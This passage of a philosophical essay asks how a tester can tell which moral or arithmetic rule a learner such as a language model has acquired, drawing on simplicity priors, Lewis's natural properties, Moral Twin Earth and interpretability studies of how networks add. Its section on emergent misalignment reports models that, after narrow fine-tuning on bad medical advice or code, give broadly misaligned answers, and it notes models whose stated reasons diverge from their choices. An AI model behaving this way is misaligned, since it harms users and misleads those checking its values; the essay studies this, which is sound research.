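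Harman proposes measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by the processing needed to use it, instead of the symbols needed to write it. He has to apply the symbol's definition and do several multiplications to work out 2$7, whereas he knows 2 × 7 immediately. This is an improvement, because renaming a rule doesn't make it easier to apply. But he accepts that practice changes which steps are immediate. A child works out 4 × 7 by adding sevens, while an adult knows the answer. Someone drilled in "$" from infancy might see at once that 2$7 is −130. Simplicity in this sense is relative to a thinker, and Harman adds that it also depends on the questions that thinker wants to answer.

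That is awkward for anyone who wants to use simplicity as a guide to the colour of emeralds, which doesn't depend on what people find easy to think. It is less awkward for a tester, because the rule Ben acquired probably depends on what he finds easy to learn. She needs to know which rules are simple for him, and she doesn't need a language that is correct for every purpose.

In algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this length can depend on the choice of programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, A and B, someone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B. If the interpreter is c bits long, every program in B can be turned into a program in A that is at most c bits longer. The same is true in the other direction, possibly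 with a different constant. The lengths of a rule's shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the rule is.

So no language can make deviant rules shorter without limit. If a badly chosen language makes a deviant rule 1,000 bits shorter than the ordinary one, 316 independent verdicts that each favour the ordinary rule by nine to one will outweigh that advantage, since each is worth about 3.17 bits. Wheeler (2016) argues that algorithmic information theory can also help with laws of nature. On one well-known account, the laws are the system of statements that best combines simplicity with strength, and its defenders usually need a list of natural properties to say which system is simplest. Wheeler thinks these defenders can instead compare systems by how well each one compresses information.

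That seems more promising for the laws of nature than for a moral test. An interpreter of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of code) is tiny compared with the enormous amount of data the laws cover. Ben's 400 yes-or-no verdicts can be written out in full in 400 bits, so the choice of language could matter more than all his verdicts. And if two rules agree on every case in the test, no number of verdicts will offset the advantage that a language gives to one of them. The theorem also doesn't determine which language a given learner uses, but experiments can provide some evidence about that.

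### What neural networks learn easily

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that took seven yes-or-no features, rather than the ten in the earlier example, and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven features give 2^7 = 128 kinds of case and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible rules.

They first set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they estimated each rule's complexity by measuring how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. For their standard network, the probability of a rule fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity. The calculation about Ben assumed a prior of much the same form, but here the prior was measured in the network before it had learned anything.

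They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until every answer was right. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit those 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 cases. The standard network did much better than chance when the rule behind the answers was simple, but poorly when the rule was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible by weakening it, which they did by starting networks with larger random weights. These networks did significantly worse on simple rules, even though their simplest rules were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average rule. The number of rules grows as 2^K with their complexity K, so a probability that falls as 2^−K exactly offsets the growth. If it falls more slowly, complex rules are together more likely than simple ones because there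 are so many more of them. Ben's tester faced the same problem with the many possible cut-offs.

Networks trained on two standard image collections behaved similarly, although these networks were too large for the researchers to do the full calculation. The researchers think that for models such as GPT-4, training itself probably adds other preferences, so the results for small networks can't establish what counts as simple for a language model.

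The 64 training cases were also a random sample, whereas every case in Ben's test affected fewer than a million people. Suppose one of the seven features is whether an act affects a million people or more, and a network is trained only on the 64 kinds of case that affect fewer. A rule that ignores this feature gives the same 64 answers for large acts as for small ones, so its list of answers compresses well. If a rule instead judges large acts by their legality, the second half of its list differs from the first but is still very regular. A preference for simplicity should favour the first rule over the second, but by much less than over a rule that gives random answers for large acts.

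Addition is a less encouraging case. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on it were almost perfect with numbers as long as those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They examined six published ways of building in a bias towards the right rule. Many of these let models add longer numbers, but accuracy still collapsed beyond a certain length. To a person, addition is far simpler than a rule that works up to a certain number of digits and then breaks down, but this may not be true for a network that has to do the whole calculation with a fixed set of operations.

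### When the broad rule is the easier one

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on examples that are harmful in one narrow way becomes harmful much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write bad code or give bad medical advice may start giving disturbing answers about Hitler or world domination.

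In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Both "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad answers about everything" fit those examples. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The researchers found it hard to teach the narrow rule alone. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%. They succeeded by adding a training penalty for changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned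 answers to the general questions.

The broad solution fitted the medical training examples better than the narrow one and did so with a smaller change to the model. It also held up better against random noise added to what the model had learned. A narrow model became broadly misaligned when training continued on the same medical examples without the penalty.

Like wrong*, the narrow rule applies one standard on one side of a boundary and a different one on the other. The model tended to drop the boundary. A tester would welcome that tendency in Ben, because it would lead him to judge the parliament as he judges everyone else. In the model, the same tendency spread bad answers from medicine to everything else.

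One suggestion, from the discussion under the researchers' post, is that the narrow rule fits the training data slightly worse because some questions fall near its boundary. Suppose someone asks about a pain in the jaw, which could be a medical or a dental problem. A model with the narrow rule might put only 95% probability on this being a case for bad advice, so it would give the bad answer slightly less probability than a model that gives bad answers about everything. Training penalises that lower probability. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the experiment isn't a pure test of simplicity, because the broad rule also fits the data better.

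The researchers also leave open why bad medical advice and world domination should go together in a model. One reader suggested that training text contains many stereotypical villains but few people who are wicked only about medicine. If so, "be a villain" may be something like a basic term for a language model, and "be a villain only about medicine" would take longer to describe.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for other solutions. None of the strong runs fitted the narrow examples equally well while leaving the model better aligned in general. They could also use the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that what a model learns from narrow examples depends heavily on what it has already learned.

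*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow training, but finds the effect very sensitive to minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed enough to cure a misaligned model, but much of this was due to the lengths of the responses. Once the researchers evened these out, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly. A model therefore doesn't always end up with the broad rule, and something as trivial as the length of an answer can affect the outcome.

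### Arbitrary cut-offs and simple proxies

Researchers have long known that networks can do well in training by learning a proxy, which they call a *shortcut*. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* discusses the Perceptron, an early single-layer network that failed to master vision as people had hoped. The paper argues that a simple solution to a problem as hard as vision probably relies on a shortcut and will fail when conditions change. It therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, which is the opposite of the advice to prefer them.

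Both pieces of advice can be right, because they concern different rivals to the ordinary rule. Wrong* is the ordinary rule with something added, so it is longer in any language in which "wrong" is a basic term and "wrong*" is not. A proxy such as "widely condemned" replaces the ordinary rule with a different one, which may well be shorter, especially for a language model. The proxy's advantage in simplicity is greater if wrongness has no short description.

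Suppose that "condemned by the people around them" is ten bits shorter than "wrong" for some model. Before any testing, this proxy is then 2^10 = 1,024 times more likely than "wrong" to be the rule the model has learned. Asking about muggings won't change that, because both rules give the same verdict. But the rules differ on cases like the slave trader and the baker. If each verdict that fits "wrong" is nine times more likely under "wrong" than under the proxy, four such verdicts would make "wrong" about six times more likely overall. The tester has to rely on the prior to dismiss rules with cut-offs, since the sceptic can always move a cut-off beyond the cases tested. She should therefore spend most of her questions on simple proxies and few on strange exceptions, unless she has some reason to suspect a particular one.

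*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* also uses a small, low-capacity network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut. A tester could similarly give her moral questions to a very small model, or to a program that only counts words like "steal" and "betray". If the program passes, a large model's success on the same questions is no evidence that it has learned anything better. A very small model's success is harder to interpret, because even small models may know a lot about morality. Gemma 3 4B's high score on the revised essay test was hard to interpret for this reason.

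## Natural properties and practical role as what fixes moral reference

Simplicity can at best help a tester work out which rule Ben has acquired. The philosopher David Lewis thought something like simplicity also helps make it true that a person has one concept and not another. He had in mind a feature of properties themselves, which doesn't vary with the language used to describe them.

### Lewis on natural properties

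In one sense of "property", the members of any collection share a property that nothing else has, even if the collection is Norway, the Eiffel Tower and your left shoe. David Lewis said that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He thought that only a few properties mark real similarities, and he called these *natural*. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Other properties are natural to some degree, and being green is far more natural than being grue.

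Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that the correct interpretation of someone's words and thoughts is the one that best combines fitting what the person says and does with assigning natural properties. Philosophers call this view *reference magnetism*, because natural properties seem to attract words. A word can still mean something unnatural, as "grue" does, but only if its use fits that meaning much better than it fits the alternatives.

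Lewis thinks that fit with behaviour alone would settle very little about what someone believes and wants. Suppose two possible worlds would look the same to Ben all his life, and he would do the same things in both. In one, some people he will never hear of are happy, and in the other they are miserable. On a sensible interpretation, Ben gives the happy world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the miserable one a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. Together they contribute 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to the expected value of his choices. If we swap the numbers, so that Ben expects the misery and wants it, the total is still 9, and his behaviour makes as much sense as before. Even a complete list of what Ben would do in every situation would therefore leave open whether he wishes strangers well.

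Lewis excludes the perverse interpretation by also presuming that people have reasonable attitudes with fairly natural contents. For example, he presumes that they want a long life, rather than a long life if they were born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday.

Lewis applies the same idea to Kripke's puzzle. The naive answer is that Anna means plus because adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding is doing something different. Lewis thinks this is right, provided that sums resemble one another in a way that "quums" don't. Neither function is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it does one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers. Someone could still intend to quadd, but Anna has done nothing to make that the better interpretation.

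Lewis's account answers two objections that simplicity could not. The first was that whether "wrong" or "wrong*" needs a cut-off in its definition depends on which terms a learner starts with. If Lewis is right, the more natural property is the simpler one whatever terms she starts with. The second concerned the chess player who has never captured en passant. Her case is not a problem because an interpretation also has to fit what she would do if the position came up.

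Lewis believes in this constraint because he thinks our language plainly has a fairly definite meaning, and our use of it isn't enough to explain this. Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any definite meaning to explain, so the argument can't convert him. But the constraint does provide a candidate for the fact he said was missing. An omniscient God could look at Anna's habits and at the natural properties, and see that she meant plus.

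### Moral Twin Earth

Whether this works for "wrong" depends on how much two people's verdicts can differ before their words mean different things. The standard example is based on one Hilary Putnam gave in 1975, of a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that when people there say "water" they mean XYZ, although they use the word just as we do. A natural explanation is that "water" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Richard Boyd extended this causal theory to moral terms.

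Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth, which Väyrynen sets out in detail in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. People on both planets use moral words to decide what to do and to criticise one another, and they treat what is "good" or "right" as especially important. In the example, people on Earth apply these words according to what produces the most happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply them according to whether everyone could act the same way, which is roughly Kant's categorical imperative. Different properties cause the two groups to use their words as they do, so Boyd's causal theory seems to imply that the words refer to different things. But if an Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't, they seem to disagree.

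If they do disagree, they are talking about the same thing, so someone whose answers deviate need not have a different concept. Suppose a tester who accepts Kant's theory gives 400 cases to a visitor who accepts the happiness theory, and the visitor departs from the answer key on 60 of them. The score of 85% measures how far the visitor shares the tester's moral theory. It doesn't show whether the visitor has the concept of wrongness, and neither would a score of 50%. Likewise, the slave trader who never sees anything wrong with selling a child can mean the same thing by "wrong" as the abolitionists do. Warren's dispositional account could not allow this.

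Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, doubts that people have a firm intuition about such remote cases. An ancient Egyptian and an Aztec who seem to disagree about whether it is permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart might want different things done, or use a word differently, without contradicting each other. Dogramaci suggests that each community has its own concept of permission and applies it more or less correctly. But individuals defer to their communities, so a racist congressman doesn't have a private concept that makes his views true. On this view, Ben's odd verdicts would usually be mistakes, while a whole society's would be evidence of a different concept. It is hard to say which community a language model would defer to, since it learned from the writing of so many.

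Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their intuitions against one attempt to explain them away. Väyrynen replies on Boyd's behalf without rejecting those intuitions in general. Boyd required that some people who use a term be fairly good at finding out about what it refers to. If the two planets' views would gradually converge through further reasoning, Boyd can say that they were discussing the same property all along. If their views would never converge, even without bias or bad luck, then one side's best methods lead it further and further from the truth about goodness, and it is no longer obvious that this side is talking about goodness.

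This reply suggests that a tester should look at how verdicts change under argument, since two thinkers with the same record today may respond differently to objections. But it doesn't cover a case that Golub describes in *Normative reference as a normative question*, a community whose morality consists of preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. We would count hardly any of its moral beliefs as true, so on Boyd's theory its moral words would refer to something else or to nothing. Golub has a strong intuition that we disagree with these people about what is wrong, but accepts that someone without the intuition has no reason to be persuaded.

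### Whether wrongness attracts the word "wrong"

Magnetism could explain how people with such different theories can talk about the same thing. In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson argued that wrongness is a highly natural property, and that this makes both planets' words refer to it even though it fits one planet's use badly. If Kant is right about what wrongness is, people who judge by happiness are also talking about violations of the categorical imperative, but are often mistaken about which acts are violations.

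Wrongness doesn't look very natural, though. Lewis seems to measure a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, and nobody knows how to define wrongness in those terms. Some philosophers think that wrong acts have nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms. Dunaway and McPherson therefore drop Lewis's measure. They propose that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and that moral theory is a serious science.

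According to Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, this creates a new problem, because other sciences have basic properties too. He imagines a community of egoists who believe that the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Maximising self-interest may well be a basic property in economics or psychology. Suppose interpretations get up to 10 points for naturalness and up to 10 for fit (the scores are invented):

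| Who uses "wrong" | What it might mean | Naturalness | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers in the happiness theory | Violating the categorical imperative | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Believers in the happiness theory | Failing to maximise happiness | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Egoists | Violating the categorical imperative | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Egoists | Failing to maximise self-interest | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Magnetism correctly implies that believers in the happiness theory disagree with Kantians. But it also implies that egoists are talking about self-interest and are nearly always right about it. Williams thinks no adjustment will help, because on any account of what makes a property natural, some property other than wrongness will probably qualify, and a community could mistake that property for wrongness.

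For similar reasons, magnetism rules out some deviant interpretations of Ben's word better than others. Wrong* is wrongness with something added, so it is less natural than wrongness, however natural wrongness is. But "causes suffering" may be more natural than "wrong" by Lewis's measure. If Ben's verdicts follow suffering in 390 of 400 cases, and naturalness counts for enough in fixing reference, then his word would mean "causes suffering" and the other ten verdicts would be mistakes, even if he reached them with great care.

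If magnetism is right, moral words refer to the simplest property that fits their use tolerably well, so a moral theory is more likely to be true if it is simple. That favours utilitarianism, which has one basic principle, over the view that there are several independent duties, such as keeping promises and helping people in need. Someone who believes in several duties could reasonably object to magnetism on this ground, since a theory about how words get their meaning seems the wrong way to settle how many duties people have.

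### Williams's argument from blame

The inhabitants of the two planets use their moral judgements in the same way. Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, proposes that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and determines which property, if any, it stands for. His first suggestion for "wrong", as Williams reports it, is that someone who judges an act wrong goes on to judge that not doing it is better, all things considered, than doing it.

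It isn't obvious how such a practical role could pick out a property. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that the role is too thin to do so, because it specifies how a judgement affects motives, feelings and actions, while the property has to settle exactly which possible acts are wrong. They do see the attraction of having practical role fix reference, since it would let humans disagree about ethics with intelligent spiders.

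In Williams's theory, as in Lewis's, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes the most sense of her actions and experiences. For Williams, this means showing her as responding well to good reasons. Someone who has seen 500 green emeralds has reason to believe that all emeralds are green and no reason to believe that all are grue, so other things being equal, an interpretation that gives her the first belief is better. Naturalness does not make an interpretation better in its own right. It matters only for concepts that people use to generalise from experience, and only if natural properties are the ones they have reason to generalise about.

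For moral concepts, he works with a role centred on blame. Suppose Sally has a concept, W. When she judges that someone's act is W, she blames the person for it unless she thinks there was an excuse, and when she judges that it isn't W, she doesn't. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W and that his tactical voting wasn't. Williams then relies on four claims about anyone who responds well to reasons:

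1. If she judges that an unexcused act is wrong, she blames the person for it.
2. Judging that the act has some other property doesn't directly make her blame the person, unless that property guarantees that the act is wrong.
3. If she judges that an act is not wrong, she doesn't blame the person for it.
4. Judging that the act lacks some other property doesn't directly stop her from blaming the person, unless every wrong act has that property.

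If W is to make sense of Sally's blame, it must therefore stand for a property that guarantees wrongness and that every wrong act has. Only wrongness, or a property that applies to exactly the same acts, meets both conditions. If Kant is right, "fails to maximise happiness" is excluded because some acts fail to maximise happiness without being wrong. "Deceives someone for personal gain" is too narrow. Harry's vote might not be deceitful and still deserve blame for another reason. (Williams assumes that Kant is right only to have an example, and the argument has the same form for other moral theories.)

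Wrong* fails both conditions. The engineer who warned people about the dam did something that was wrong* but not wrong, so judging it wrong* is no reason to blame her. The parliament that stripped people of their citizenship did something that was wrong but not wrong*, so judging that it wasn't wrong* is no reason to withhold blame. If Ben's verdicts guide his blame in the same way that Sally's guide hers, his word means wrong. The same is true of the man who sincerely believes that only the law has authority over large acts, though we couldn't tell him apart from someone who meant wrong* by his verdicts alone.

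The argument relies heavily on its moral premises, which also let Williams answer Schroeter and Schroeter. The role links W to blame, and the moral truth about which acts deserve blame supplies the rest of what fixes W's reference. This requires that there be such a truth, so the argument can't help a nihilist. Sinclair (2018), in *Conceptual role semantics and the reference of moral concepts*, argues that the most plausible theories of this kind, which appeal only to roles inside the thinker's mind, don't fit with the claim that moral concepts refer to robust properties. If that is right, a role might still show that someone has a moral concept without giving the concept a definite extension.

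### Sally and Suzy

Williams also assumes that making the best sense of Sally overall means making the best sense of the link between W and blame. He admits that this isn't true of everyone. Suzy blames people just as Sally does, but she also moves directly from "this fails to maximise happiness" to "this is W", and nothing could make her give up that step. The step is unreasonable if her W means wrong, and her blame is unreasonable if it means failing to maximise happiness. Williams thinks there is no fact about which of the two she means. Sally may accept the same theory of morality as Suzy, but she reached it by considering cases and arguing with people she trusts, so her belief is reasonable even if false.

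Williams considers Suzy very strange, but Dogramaci thinks that she is ordinary and that Sally is the rarity. Jeremy Bentham held that utilitarianism was true by definition, but a man who thinks a pork chop is fine to eat doesn't first consult a theory that permits eating pigs. Dogramaci also doubts that it is so easy to hold a false moral belief reasonably. Some philosophers think that the evidence for moral truths is available to everyone, and that people who miss them are unreasonable however hard they have thought. If these philosophers are right, Sally is no better off than Suzy, and it could be indeterminate what a great many people mean by "wrong".

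The pork chop isn't a very good example of this. The man's verdict is immediate, but he might well give it up after visiting a slaughterhouse, whereas Suzy would not give up her rule for anything. Williams also allows that people without any theory can reach reasonable verdicts one case at a time. Dogramaci's point about evidence is harder to answer. The role Williams describes includes only what follows from a moral judgement. If it also included how people ought to arrive at one, communities that relied on different moral evidence could have different concepts.

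A tester can tell Suzy and Sally apart by asking them about someone who thinks it is wrong to break a promise for a tiny gain in happiness. Suzy should say that the person doesn't understand the word "wrong". Sally should say that the person is mistaken and try to explain why. She should also be able to imagine evidence that would change her mind.

### What a test of role would look for

If the same practical role guarantees the same reference, a tester can find out whether Ben shares her concept of wrongness without knowing which acts are wrong, even when there is reasonable disagreement about the dam. But she has to find out what Ben does with his verdicts.

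Suppose Ben hears that a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug, and he blames her. If he then learns that the pharmacy had mislabelled the bottle, his blame should fade, though he may still think she shouldn't have given the drug. If he learns that it was the right drug after all, he should give up both that judgement and the blame. Similarly, a man who is angry that a colleague got the promotion he wanted should stop blaming the colleague once he accepts that the colleague did nothing wrong, though perhaps he need not stop being angry.

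To test choice, the tester could offer Ben something he wants in return for an act he has called wrong, and see whether his verdict makes him more reluctant to accept. Guilt is to his own acts what blame is to other people's. If he learns that a joke he made last year lost a friend her job, he should feel worse if he concludes that making it was wrong than if he concludes that the outcome was bad luck.

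Such a test can detect people whom a test of verdicts would miss. An anthropologist who had lived for years in Golub's honour community could predict its members' verdicts perfectly and use their word for "wrong" when talking to them. But when she said that an act of mercy was "wrong", she wouldn't think worse of the person who did it. Her verdict record would be better than most members', but her word would not have the role that theirs does.

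A tester who doesn't find this practical role can't conclude much, because someone who is severely depressed, or who simply doesn't care, may judge an act wrong and feel nothing. Williams claims only that a concept with this role refers to wrongness, and leaves open whether a person could have the concept without the role. Finding the role is therefore still good evidence that someone has the concept.

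A language model can write an indignant letter or a tearful apology on request, so its words of blame and guilt may only give a tester more text to assess. Choices are easier to observe. A tester could ask a model whether it is wrong to read a customer's private messages, and in a separate session give it a task that it could finish faster by reading them. If the model avoids the messages, she can change the facts, for instance by adding the customer's permission, so that it no longer calls reading them wrong, and see whether its behaviour changes too. Kasat and colleagues found models whose lofty reasons didn't match their choices, and such a model would probably do badly on this test. But a model with no feelings might still have a concept with a role like the one Wedgwood describes, which concerns which act is better and doesn't mention blame. Williams thinks that several roles could pick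 out the same property, as long as the corresponding claims about good reasons are true.

### A deviant role

Kripke's sceptic can apply his argument to roles as easily as to verdicts. All the blame that anyone has observed in Ben concerned acts that affected fewer than a million people. That fits the ordinary role, and it also fits this one:

- if an act affects fewer than a million people, judging it W makes Ben blame whoever did it, and judging it not W stops him
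- if an act affects a million people or more, judging it W makes him expect a prosecution, and judging it not W makes him expect none

It would be reasonable to blame people for small acts that are wrong and to expect prosecutions for large acts that are illegal. So wrong*, which is wrongness for small acts and illegality for large ones, is the property that makes the best sense of the deviant role. By Williams's method, someone with that role would probably mean wrong*. His argument shows what Ben means if Ben has the ordinary role, and the sceptic now asks what makes it true that Ben has that role.

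Part of the answer is that Ben would blame the parliament if he heard about its act, even if no one ever tells him. That excludes this deviant role and any other whose cut-off falls among acts he can understand. For acts too complicated for anyone to understand, appealing to roles raises the same difficulty as appealing to dispositions to give verdicts. Lewis could add that the deviant role is less natural because its definition needs an extra disjunction, but Williams can't easily say this, because he gives naturalness no weight of its own. The sceptic can also ask what makes Ben's reaction to the parliament blame, rather than a state that is blame for small acts and something else for large ones. Williams assumes that people's actions and experiences already have content, so he doesn't try to answer doubts this basic.

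The evidential question is easier. A tester who has watched Ben's verdicts affect his choices, his blame and his guilt has more to go on than a longer list of verdicts. If those effects are independent of one another, a deviant role needs a separate exception for each, and a rule with three exceptions is longer and less likely than a rule with one. But if they all have the same cause, one exception in that cause would change them all.

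## Looking inside the system for the rule it follows

If Ben's verdicts, choices and blame all have the same cause, the tester could examine that cause directly instead of collecting more of its effects. Nobody can examine a human brain in nearly enough detail to do this. But researchers who have a language model's weights can read every number in the model and rerun it as often as they like with any part changed.

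Suppose two pocket calculators have given the right answer to every sum so far. One adds and the other quadds, which means it has to compare both numbers with 57 first. If nobody has ever entered a number above 56, their records are equally good. An engineer who opened them could still tell them apart, because only one contains a circuit for comparing numbers with 57. The reply to the sceptic is therefore that two systems with the same record may compute their answers differently, and that the computation shows which rule each one follows.

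Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a version of this for neural networks. They think a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own outputs, which researchers can extract. They call an account of the network faithful only if it matches the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also hold that inputs and outputs aren't enough evidence of the mechanism between them, so serious research on what language models can do has to look inside the models.

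### Kripke on machines

On pages 32 to 35 of his book, Kripke considers the suggestion that Anna means plus because she works like a machine that adds, or because she could build a machine that does what she means by "plus". He replies that "machine" can mean a program or a physical object. A program is a set of instructions, and the sceptic can ask what they mean, just as he asked Anna what she meant by "count".

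A physical machine can handle only numbers up to some size, and it can break down when gears slip or wires melt. If a machine displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57, it might be making a mistake in addition or computing quaddition correctly. To call the 5 a fault, we have to know which program the machine is supposed to run. Usually the designer can tell us, but then we are relying on the designer's intention, and the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention to build an adding machine. Kripke points out that a designer might have planned for the gears to slip, in which case the same event wouldn't be a fault.

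The objection seems weaker when a separate part of the machine causes the departure from addition. Calling the second calculator an adding machine with a fault would mean saying that its comparing circuit is faulty, although that circuit works perfectly every time. The objection is stronger when the same parts produce both right and wrong answers. A language model also has no designer to consult about whether a wrong answer is a fault, because the part of it that adds developed in training and nobody wrote it.

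### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how a network learned to add, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where three hours after 11 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, so 68 + 57 came to 12 (125 − 113).

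There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers on such a clock, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it got those pairs right and did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what it was then doing. In effect, it places each number on a dial and adds by turning the dial further:

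1. It converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. It uses five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first dial, adding 1 turns the hand through 14/113 of a full circle.
2. On each dial it works out the position of the sum, using the identity cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c). This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
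4. It adds up the results from the five dials and gives the answer with the highest total.

If the five dials count equally, the answer 12 to the sum 68 + 57 scores a total of 5. On the first dial, the answer 20 scores 0.998, almost as high as the score for 12, but its total across all five is only about 1.4. The sceptic's answer, 5, totals about −0.4.

A formula of this kind, with the dials weighted to fit, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved on its original performance.

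Nothing in this procedure depends on whether a number is below 57, so the network isn't following quus. The researchers could also check all 12,769 pairs, which leaves no untested cases. But the network isn't following plus either, because its rule agrees with plus only when the total is below 113. Anyone who expected ordinary addition would have to call the rule deviant. A tester who had seen only totals below 113 couldn't have detected this from the answers, but an engineer could have found the 113 in the weights. The reply to the sceptic works very well here, for a tiny network with a single task that the researchers chose.

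Even a complete record of a network's answers doesn't settle how it gets them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks can add numbers in several ways when each number is a single token. It also reports that how they come to represent the numbers depends randomly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

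### How Llama adds

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 1,000, each of which is a single token in that model. To find which parts of the model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity from a different calculation and measured how much the answer changed.

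About 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the middle and later layers did most of the calculation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, but their small contributions together make 158 the most likely. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the calculations that fitted it fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish from both a general method and a memorised table.

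For numbers up to 1,000, this mechanism supports plus over quus, since the contributions usually add up to the right sum and nothing in it makes the answer 5 whenever a number reaches 57. It supports neither rule beyond 1,000, because even a thousand neurons that each respond to a limited range of answers, such as 150 to 180, give no evidence about which rule applies when the answer is 40,000.

The model also gets some calculations within the range wrong. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that too few neurons applied to these, but found that more applied to them, on average, than to the ones it got right, and that the neurons gave the correct answer less support. Kripke's question about faults is hard to answer in a case like this. The weak support could be a defect in a mechanism for adding, or it could be how a mechanism for a slightly different function is supposed to work.

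Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly process in a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. In one layer, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

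These neurons also use dials, which come back to the start every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. All those numbers divide 100, so 25 and 125 give the same reading on every dial. The experiments showed signs of this, since the copied state sometimes made the model answer 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues think they have probably missed some neurons with longer periods. For 68 + 57, the correct answer, 125, and the sceptic's answer, 5, differ by 120, a multiple of 2, 5, 10 and 20, so they give the same reading on those four dials but different readings on the other two.

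For numbers from 1 to 100, the range the researchers tested, this mechanism clearly favours plus over quus. The answers alone also favour plus, since quus would give 5 for 69% of those pairs and the model was right 95% of the time. The internal evidence also shows that the same few neurons serve several tasks, so an exception in them would probably affect tasks involving months and hours too. It doesn't show how the model adds thirty-digit numbers.

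The two accounts of Llama may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to odd totals counts as a rule of thumb in the first account and as part of a dial with a period of 2 in the second. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews other proposals, including that models arrange numbers along a helix and that they have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. So researchers still disagree about which method of addition the models use, even though they can see every weight and nobody disputes the right answers.

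### Moral judgements inside language models

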